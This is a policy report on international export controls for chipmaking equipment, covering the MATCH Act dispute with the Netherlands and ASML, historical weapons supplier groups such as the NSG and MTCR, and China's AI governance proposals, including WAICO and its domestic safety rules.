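Both texts would cover almost any machine, because they apply to equipment with any American content. They would also let officials restrict components, such as the light sources in DUV machines. Washington used the same kind of leverage in 1982 with General Electric's rotors, but a French company had a licence to make those rotors, and none has a licence to make the light sources. The exemption for foreign-owned plants would protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China as long as they kept their existing factories.

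The bill's supporters have a serious case, because existing controls have let Chinese firms buy many chipmaking machines. Hindustan Times reports that these firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. One estimate puts their stock of DUV machines at 340 or more, over double the number in late 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders say that only about 40% of these chips work, compared with a normal 80%. However, a factory with enough machines can make up for some of the waste.

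In The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting immersion machines "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop it", though he has an obvious interest in selling them. Hindustan Times adds that Chinese revenue helps pay for the research that keeps ASML and the other toolmakers ahead of their Chinese rivals. That argument has weakened for ASML because its sales elsewhere are growing so fast, but it may still apply to Tokyo Electron.

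The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to put the act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law. But as of early December, neither chamber had voted on the final package and its text was not public. Hindustan Times writes that allies will have eight months to comply, which matches the 240 days in the House version.

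European governments have mostly sided with the Dutch. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The same article quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua, China's state news agency, has reason to publicise a quarrel among American allies, but the ministers objected openly. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

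### The dispute over servicing

The most contested part of the bill concerns the maintenance that ASML's engineers do on machines in Chinese factories. A ban on new sales would take time to affect some buyers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and that without maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

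IO+ also reports that Dassen warned a full ban on servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%. That seems too high for servicing alone. In the third quarter of 2026, servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales, or 28%. For a servicing ban to cut revenue by 14%, half of that income would have to come from China, which accounts for only about a fifth of ASML's sales. The estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

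A ban could also help a Chinese competitor. A pseudonymous lithography expert told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, the state-owned company that has begun making immersion tools. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. But while it learned, Aishengna would have to keep hundreds of complicated machines running without ASML's spare parts.

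According to Eastland, negotiators have softened the servicing ban into a requirement that companies get American permission. This is closer to the case-by-case decisions the Dutch government prefers, except that Washington would make them. ASML could keep servicing a factory that makes chips for washing machines but lose permission to service one that makes AI processors. It would also have to plan its staff and spare parts around licences that Washington could withdraw.

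### China's answer in minerals

China began to use its own chokepoint in July 2023, when it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that the chip industry needs. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule, which copied the American practice of controlling foreign goods based on what they contain. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the goods' value.

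The allies kept their controls despite the early restrictions. The Dutch rules took effect two months after the gallium announcement, and the Dutch government widened them a year later. The United States, however, gave way in 2025, when it suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for a pause in the rare-earth limits. That may have been a good trade, since American industry needed the minerals. But the allies learned from it that Washington might give up a control to protect its own manufacturers after asking them to bear the consequences of their own controls.

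The MATCH Act could provoke another round of retaliation. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes Chinese decrees against companies that obey foreign sanctions and predicts that Beijing will retaliate with raw materials. ASML might then face penalties in China for following American law or in the United States for breaking it. In Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters that his government wanted to make sure the bill would not pass. The Dutch government bases its objection on sovereignty, and outsiders cannot tell how much fear of retaliation adds to it.

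### Selling chips while asking allies not to sell machines

European politicians also object that the United States has relaxed its own rules. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China while pressing ASML to stop selling older machines there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," said Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, according to Freedom Bunker.

An American official could defend the combination because a chip adds to China's computing power once, whereas a lithography machine helps make new chips for many years. Selling chips could also keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. The policy is coherent, but it lets Nvidia earn money in China and the US government collect a tariff while Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales. South Korea has a similar grievance, because each H200 contains high-bandwidth memory of a kind that Korean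 companies can't freely sell to China separately.

The double standard is smaller than it was a year ago. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, and another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As Eastland describes it, the act would not bar the H200, so Washington could let those sales resume. Under both versions of the MATCH Act, if an ally weakened its controls on machines, American controls could return within about two months. Neither version gives the ally any recourse if Washington relaxes its controls on chips.

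### Ways to share the burden

The United States could compensate its allies for lost sales. If ASML lost a tenth of this year's revenue, it would lose about €4.5 billion in sales, or roughly €2.5 billion in gross profit at its current margin. Taxpayers might reasonably object to compensating a company that earned €5 billion in net income in a single quarter and can't fill all its orders. Every company would also have a reason to exaggerate its losses, because nobody can observe what it would have sold without the controls. Compensating governments for damage from retaliation would be easier to defend, but that damage would be no easier to measure.

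Shared investment would avoid direct payments. The Senate bill describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the best route to common controls, but neither text funds them. Pax Silica already promises joint investment, and new chip factories in member countries could replace some Chinese demand. The United States accounted for 13% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter and China for 23%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). But ASML already has more demand than it can meet through 2028, so extra orders would give it little incentive for now. Tokyo Electron might value them more. Shared stockpiles of rare earths would make allies less vulnerable to retaliation, but replacing China's refineries would take years.

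One response to Sefcovic's complaint would be a formal body in which allies decide on controls together. With majority voting, no single exporter could block a rule, and the United States would need its partners' consent before relaxing one. Both sides have reason to dislike this. The Dutch foreign ministry insists that each country is responsible for its own security and export policy, and Washington would have to accept that European governments could outvote it on Nvidia's licences. Requiring unanimity would avoid this problem but give every member a veto, as CoCom did. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, so agreement on China is almost impossible there.

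The allies could settle for a common list of machines and factories, which each would write into its own law. The Dutch decision to take over licensing of two ASML models in 2024 suggests that this can work. A narrow list would also do less damage to other industries than a ban on most DUV sales, which would prevent China from expanding its production of 28-nanometre chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips, which cars and consumer electronics use in large numbers. But two governments can share a list and still grant licences at very different rates, and a factory could buy a machine for ordinary chips and use it for AI processors. The Netherlands and the United States would therefore need to share licensing decisions and inspect factories together. They could start without a new treaty, which makes this the most practical of the four remedies.

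### From export controls to safety rules

An agreement on exports would still be about China's industry. Under both versions of the MATCH Act, American controls on an ally's exports can end when that ally adopts equivalent ones. Neither version offers relief to a Chinese company that tests its models for dangerous abilities or accepts inspectors in its data centres. To turn the controls into part of a safety regime, the allies would have to agree on what China could do to get them eased, and Congress would have to let the president ease them in return. The five-year expiry in the House text would give them a chance to renegotiate, if it survives in the final law.

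Safety rules would also cost different companies money. Export controls mostly hurt the sales of toolmakers in Europe and Japan, as well as some in the United States, while common tests and limits on training would mostly cost American developers. ASML, for example, would lose nothing if OpenAI had to pass a test before releasing a model. European governments could therefore offer to keep their export controls in exchange for binding safety rules on American companies. They could want this without sharing Washington's fear of China, because a runaway AI agent could attack European hospitals as easily as American ones.

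Such a bargain would require the United States to regulate its own AI developers, let its allies check that it did so, and consult them before selling advanced chips to China. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on American toolmakers as well as allied ones, but it places no requirements on American AI developers, and the Trump administration has so far resisted strict regulation of AI at home. The Netherlands and Japan have leverage because American officials would rather have their cooperation than fight them in court. If the act lets Washington control their exports without their consent, they will have less to offer in return for safety rules.

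## Nuclear, missile and chemical supplier groups

The governments now arguing with the United States over chipmaking machines have worked with it for decades in four groups that control exports of weapons technology. China belonged to none of them until 2004, when it joined one. This allows some comparison between supplier regimes with and without China.

### Four groups and China's place in them

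The groups have guidelines and lists of goods but no treaties of their own, and each member decides on export licences under its own law. All four work by consensus, so a single government can block a new member or a change to a list. The lists include dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

| Group | What prompted it | What it controls | China's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), first met in 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied | Nuclear material, reactors, enrichment equipment and related dual-use goods | Member since 2004 |
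| Australia Group, 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, with ingredients bought abroad | Chemicals, disease agents and equipment useful for chemical or biological weapons | Not a member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), 1987 | No single event; American concern about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | Missiles, drones, their parts and the technology to make them | Not a member; promised to follow the guidelines and applied to join in 2004 |
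| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | The end of CoCom, and Iraq's arms purchases before the 1991 Gulf War | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including chipmaking machines | Not a member |

The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) confirms that China takes part in the NSG but remains outside the MTCR. China has nevertheless copied much of the groups' control lists. By the end of 2002, its list of biological goods was identical to the Australia Group's and its missile list was nearly identical to the MTCR's, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. Its conventional arms list was vaguer than Wassenaar's, so Chinese exporters had more room to evade the controls.

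The MTCR has the simplest threshold. Members should presume against exporting any missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) explains that 500 kilograms is the mass of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and that 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where negotiators thought anyone might use one. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than a nuclear weapon. Members then extended the rules to smaller missiles.

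### China's missile sales to Pakistan

Victor Zaborsky writes in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that the seven founders of the MTCR regarded China as one of the countries to keep missile technology from. But China already had intercontinental missiles, and by the early 1990s it was selling missiles to other countries. One of these, the M-11, could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so it fell under the regime's strictest rule.

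The United States tried to stop these sales through sanctions and bargaining. The table is based on *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2005), a report for Congress. Much of the report's information on Chinese exports comes from press accounts of American intelligence.

| Period | What Washington did | What Beijing promised | What Chinese suppliers reportedly exported next |
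|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions over M-11 technology, then waived them | To abide by the MTCR | 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions again, then waived them | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles that reach the MTCR's threshold | Blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan |
| 2000 | Waived sanctions for past exports | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export controls | 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan in early 2001 |
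| 2001–02 | Imposed sanctions that denied China American satellites for two years | Published its controls and a list modelled on the MTCR's | Missile technology to Iran |

Washington took eight years to formally find that Pakistan had received complete M-11s. That finding would have required tougher sanctions, which would also have hurt American satellite companies. In September 1999 the US intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles, but the State Department still said it needed a "high standard of evidence". When the government made the finding in November 2000, it immediately waived the sanctions on China in return for Beijing's new promise. An American official quoted by Outlook India said the United States would also resume some commercial space business with China. Spector counts China's "decision not to transfer" M-11s in 1992 among the MTCR's successes,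 but the intelligence agencies' statement contradicts this.

China then tried to join. In June 2004 the MTCR's chairman promised to give its application "positive consideration", according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). The 34 members met in Seoul that October but could not agree to admit China. The United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies in the weeks before, and an American official told the Arms Control Association's magazine, "They're not there yet." In 2005 the members decided not to take up the question. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but they too wanted China to do more to block sensitive exports. China's application was still under review in 2026, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

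Zaborsky thought the members should admit China. Most of the Chinese companies under sanctions did no business with American firms, so the sanctions did them little harm. He argued that joint space projects would give them something to lose. The members mainly worried that China would cheat, or that it would interpret the rules narrowly and use the consensus requirement to block stricter ones.

### What the promises changed

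China eventually kept its most important promise. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials accept that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in nuclear proliferation or in transfers of complete missile systems. But Chinese companies still sell components. Between October 2023 and September 2024, the United States sanctioned Chinese companies three times for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme. In April 2026, the State Department described suppliers in China as Iran's primary source of a range of missile equipment. These accusations come from a rival government, though the sanctions name specific companies.

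China copied the Missile Technology Control Regime's control list but did not enforce it well. In the mid-2000s the Arms Control Association found that Chinese officials relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales, and that the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers. The government published no figures on the licences it refused. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, told Politico in 2017 that China had neglected enforcement for 20 years and that "over time it becomes a choice".

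It is also unclear how much the MTCR's guidelines contributed to the end of China's complete missile sales. Beijing made its promises when Washington was lifting sanctions or offering space business, and may have made them in return. Pakistan also had less need for complete missiles once it could make its own with Chinese help.

China did join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the biggest changes in its nuclear export policy came years earlier. In 1996 it promised not to help nuclear facilities that lacked international inspections, and in 1997 it promised to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return for the second promise, President Clinton agreed to implement a stalled agreement that would let American companies sell reactors to China. This was again a bargain between two governments, outside any supplier group.

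Membership did not settle the remaining dispute over reactors for Pakistan. The NSG's guidelines forbid members to build reactors in a country that doesn't accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities, and Pakistan doesn't. China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma on 5 May 2004, and the NSG admitted China on 28 May, so the contract was exempt as an existing commitment. But China later agreed to build more reactors there, and the United States argues that only the first two comply with the guidelines.

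China belongs to the NSG but openly went ahead with projects that Washington considers a violation. It is not a member of the MTCR, and although it stopped selling complete missiles, it failed to control its companies. Two cases are too few to show that membership makes no difference, but they give little reason to think that admitting China to the MTCR would have stopped the trade in components.

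### Whether controls delayed weapons programmes

As with CoCom, nobody knows what would have happened without the controls, so researchers have to infer their effect from the history of programmes that faced them.

For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of 21 programmes to build gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries and examined what it takes to build a centrifuge. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently, he said, and nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

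Kemp's sample contains only countries that started a centrifuge programme, so it can't show how many others the controls discouraged from trying. He also allows for exceptions, such as Libya and possibly Iraq, whose institutions seem to have been bad at running research programmes. Technical barriers can make that weakness worse, so controls may still delay a badly organised state.

*Ringing in Proliferation*, also in *International Security*, reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and found that none had significantly cut development times, although they could buy from illicit networks. They lacked tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through practice and can't get from a drawing. Controls may have worked by leaving these states with smugglers instead of experienced suppliers who could have taught them. Or foreign goods may matter less than skill, in which case even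 perfect controls would have delayed them little.

Would-be nuclear states rarely develop programmes without outside help, according to Carnegie's (2010) summary of a discussion with the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright. This is compatible with Kemp's findings, because a state may buy centrifuge parts to save trouble even if it could make them itself. But it means that a state's purchases do not show that a ban would have stopped it.

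The evidence on missiles consists mostly of individual cases. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended a joint missile project, the Condor II, in 1990, and Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan gave up programmes over the next few years. Spector credits the MTCR with helping diplomats end these programmes, but adds that new governments, the Soviet collapse and many states' wish to join the Western economic and security system also helped. A more sceptical article from the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best" and says that even in the best cases the embargo was only a contributing factor. Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India expanded their missile forces outside the regime. These five believed they needed missiles for their security, which probably mattered more than how hard the parts were to buy.

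### The Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge technology in Europe and used it to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which became public in early 2004. His network used middlemen in Europe, some of them in Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) countries, and had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member. The NSG had been set up mainly to restrain a few industrial countries and was badly prepared for a buyer that began selling the technology itself.

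China had helped Pakistan before joining the NSG. A later edition of Kan's report, the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, cites Khan's account that in 1982 China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the blueprint of a bomb China had already tested. The report adds that China received centrifuge technology in return. American intelligence reportedly found that Khan later sold a Chinese bomb design to Libya.

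Chinese companies also supplied small but important parts. In the mid-1990s one sold Pakistan ring magnets for its centrifuge bearings, 5,000 of them according to a press account, in an order worth about $70,000. American officials considered sanctions but worried about American companies with business in China, including Westinghouse and Boeing. They decided against sanctions after Beijing promised to assist only nuclear facilities under inspection.

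### The exemption for India

In 2008 the NSG's members weakened their own rule by allowing nuclear exports to India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India's nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The United States had agreed in July 2005 to provide India with civilian nuclear technology, and needed the group's consent. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, open those reactors to inspection and bring its export controls into line with the NSG's and the MTCR's.

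The NSG's exemption for India showed that a country with a powerful friend could get around the rules, though supporters could argue that it also brought a responsible outsider closer to them. In October 2008, the month after the NSG's decision, China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. The exemption probably didn't give Beijing the idea, because Pakistani officials had said in 2005, before the American agreement with India, that China wanted to build more. But it made it harder for Washington to object on principle.

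India joined the MTCR in 2016 without giving up its long-range missiles, while China's application was still pending. That year China opposed India's application to join the NSG, where any member can block an applicant.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Supplier groups have worked best when few companies made the goods, buyers could not easily find substitutes, the target country was weak or wanted good relations with the members, and a treaty gave exporters a legal reason to refuse sales. Advanced chips meet some of these conditions better than nuclear goods do, but China fits the condition about the target country very poorly.

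The number of suppliers favours a chip regime. Suppose each maker of a controlled good has a 5% chance of selling it to a forbidden buyer in a given period, independently of the others. With n makers, the chance that at least one of them sells is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each supplier independently had a 5% chance of breaking a ban, the chance that at least one would break it would be 26% to 95% for nuclear dual-use goods, using Belfield's range of 6 to 59 manufacturers. It would be 14% for a step in the chip supply chain with three firms, and 5% for a monopoly such as ASML's in EUV machines. In practice the risks aren't independent, since one government may control several firms, but concentration still makes a ban much easier to enforce.

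The history of the centrifuge also shows how long such an advantage might last. A design from the 1960s can still make material for a bomb, so nuclear controls weakened as ordinary industry caught up with that design. Chips age quickly, so this comparison is weaker if the aim is to keep China behind. Chip controls are more like nuclear controls if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms will let older chips reach it.

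As a target of supplier controls, China today is more like China in 1987 than Libya in 2003. The MTCR's founders could deny China some missile technology in 1987, but they couldn't take away the missiles it had or stop it selling them. A group that withheld chips from China now would face a country that already trains advanced models, publishes some of them and is starting to offer its own chips abroad.

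Chip controls also have a weaker legal basis than nuclear controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to supply nuclear material without inspections, and most of the states that suppliers watch have promised not to build nuclear weapons. No state has made a similar promise about training frontier models, so a government that refuses to sell chips to China is enforcing its own policy, not a Chinese commitment. The MTCR had the same problem with missiles, and the United States had to rely on its own sanctions law.

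Software is even harder to control because it crosses borders more easily than a centrifuge. Khan's customers received centrifuge designs and, in Libya's case, a bomb design, but they still needed uranium, factories and experienced engineers. A lack of tacit knowledge seems to have slowed nuclear programmes even when controls failed, but it would give little protection against the spread of AI models, because running a copied model takes much less skill than building a centrifuge.

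A group without China could still write technical rules that were useful beyond its members. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* credits the MTCR's small expert groups with keeping its list detailed and up to date. The UN Security Council later used that list to define which missile goods countries could not send to North Korea or Iran. China voted for sanctions on both countries, and so helped give legal force to a list it had no part in writing.

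## China's own proposals for governing AI

China wants to help write the rules for AI from the start, unlike with missile technology. Beijing has issued a series of proposals since October 2023, and in July 2026 it founded an organisation in Shanghai to carry them out. The proposals offer more to countries that lack AI than to countries worried about frontier models. China's rules for its own companies are stricter, and they give a better idea of what Beijing might accept in a regime that others led.

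### Statements and resolutions, 2023–2025

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a short statement of principles, including that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes groups of states that obstruct others or cut them out of the supply chain. The timing made it fairly obvious that this was aimed at the United States, which the initiative doesn't name.

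In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The United States supported it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Neither government gave up much, because both resolutions were non-binding and covered only civilian uses.

China has also used its annual AI conference in Shanghai to present proposals. The 2024 conference produced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which links AI development to safety, controllability and fairness. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), a longer document released at the 2025 conference, describes AI as an "international public good".

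| Text | Form | Main request to other states | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government statement | Respect every country's right to develop AI, and keep AI under human control | No |
| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Help developing countries to use AI | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Conference document | Cooperate on infrastructure, data, standards and safety | No |
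| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Treaty | Join and fund a permanent organisation | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force |

Much of these texts is about development and access. The action plan covers data centres, clean power and public services as well as research. At the 2026 conference Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A thousand places a year is a small number for countries with most of the world's population, though even two might help a ministry that has no AI specialists.

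The sovereignty provisions of the 2023 initiative would require companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and would forbid governments from using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. A safety regime could build on the local-law rule, which would let each government insist on testing foreign models. But a government could also cite sovereignty to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

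China's opposition to technology blocs is mainly a complaint about chip controls. Xi repeated this complaint in July 2026, openly criticising restrictions on advanced semiconductors, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China itself restricts exports of rare earths and some AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms, so it evidently doesn't object to export controls in general.

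Beijing also wants the UN to have a central role. The 2023 initiative supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, and the action plan backs the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where a group of chip-producing countries would be a small minority.

The proposals come closest to a safety regime in their passages on human control and safety. The 2023 initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to the risk they pose. The action plan also calls for sharing information about threats and responding jointly to emergencies. Neither text gives a threshold for dangerous abilities, names anyone to run the tests, or sets a consequence for developers whose models fail.

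### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country formally announced it would join until the agreement to establish it was signed a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The table combines the 29 founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* with the eight states that signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November.

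| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
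| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The Business Times' *Waico* points out that none of WAICO's first 29 members belonged to the G7 or the EU. China is the only member that trains models near the frontier, so a WAICO safety rule for frontier developers would apply almost entirely to Chinese companies unless the United States joined.

#### Powers and voting

The founding agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI, according to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who goes through it article by article on an international law blog. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. One of its four purposes is to address AI risks together and promote safe and trustworthy AI. But none of the provisions he describes obliges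 members to test models, report incidents, secure model weights or limit training.

A Council of all the members takes decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as at least two-thirds of all members attend. In an organisation with n members, the smallest number of votes that can carry a decision is therefore about

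2/3 × 2/3 × n = 4n/9,

or 44% of the membership. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 of them could decide. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is just short of two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough, and fewer if some states abstained.

China has no veto under these rules, unlike in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But it will have more influence in WAICO than its single vote gives it, because it is the host and will probably be one of the largest contributors. Members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the Council may adjust it for their ability to pay. The organisation can also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims.

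It is less clear what the Council can require of members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But the functions he lists are about coordination and consensus, so a government that disliked a guideline could argue that it had never agreed to be bound by such decisions. It could also leave the organisation with a year's notice.

#### Ratification and first steps

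The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The same article gives 26 November as the date the agreement itself enters into force, apparently a confusion with the decree's date. Unless a third state has ratified, the organisation does not yet legally exist.

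Magliveras worries about the low threshold. If only three states ratified, two would make a quorum, and WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. So few ratifications seem unlikely with 38 signatories, but some could take years to ratify.

Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. Iran also asked for all countries to have affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". The complaint was unsurprising because Iran is under American sanctions, but it also shows what some members hope to get from Beijing.

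### Safety rules inside China

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. A 2024 standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers ask.

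These tests are mostly about what a model says, and censorship is one of their purposes. A model could pass them all and still be good at breaking into computer networks. But Chinese regulators already have a working procedure for holding back a model until it passes, and they could add tests for dangerous abilities to it. It would be harder to cover models that a company uses internally or whose weights it publishes only abroad. The rules largely miss these models because they apply to services offered to the public in China.

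China's advice on frontier risks comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 proposed a separate tier for advanced systems. Developers would have to register any system whose computing and reasoning abilities passed an unspecified threshold, and protect it throughout its life. A second version in September 2025 covered loss of human control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also proposed grading systems by their ability, their use and the number of people affected. Neither version is legally binding, although Chinese regulators sometimes turn such advice into binding standards.

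The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas Britain's AISI is a government body with its own testing staff. The association can bring scientists together and represent them abroad, but it can't order a company to hand over a model.

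Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. These included having testers attack their models to find weaknesses and being more open about safety. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had gone further in May 2024 by signing international commitments that others had drafted, announced at the AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

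Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies keep these promises. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published results of safety tests. Anthropic competes with these companies, though, and its count covers only published results. Some of the other ten may have tested their models privately, but other governments could not rely on those tests without seeing the methods and results.

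The table compares what China has proposed abroad with what it has done at home on each of the five tasks of a safety regime.

| Task | China's international proposals | Inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Tests graded by risk; shared technical standards | Compulsory tests, mainly of content; non-binding advice on frontier risks |
| Incident reporting | Exchange of information about threats | Since November 2025, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours |
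| Limits on training | None | None in force; TC260 suggested registering the most capable systems |
| Security of model weights | Nothing specific, and support for open-source development | General cybersecurity and data law |
| Denial to outsiders | Cooperation against terrorists and criminals; opposition to denial aimed at states | Export licences for certain minerals and technologies |

China has made the most progress on testing and incident reporting. A hospital attacked by a runaway AI agent would presumably have to report the attack as a cybersecurity incident. This requirement would give Beijing part of the domestic system that Triolo thinks each government needs before it can notify other governments. China has no more to offer on limits to AI training than the Trump administration does.

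### A basis for common rules, or a bid for influence

On a favourable reading, China's proposals give negotiators enough to work with. They have included human control and risk-based testing since 2023, and any state can join the WAICO treaty. WAICO's Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so members could create an office for incident reports without amending the treaty. Xinhua reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

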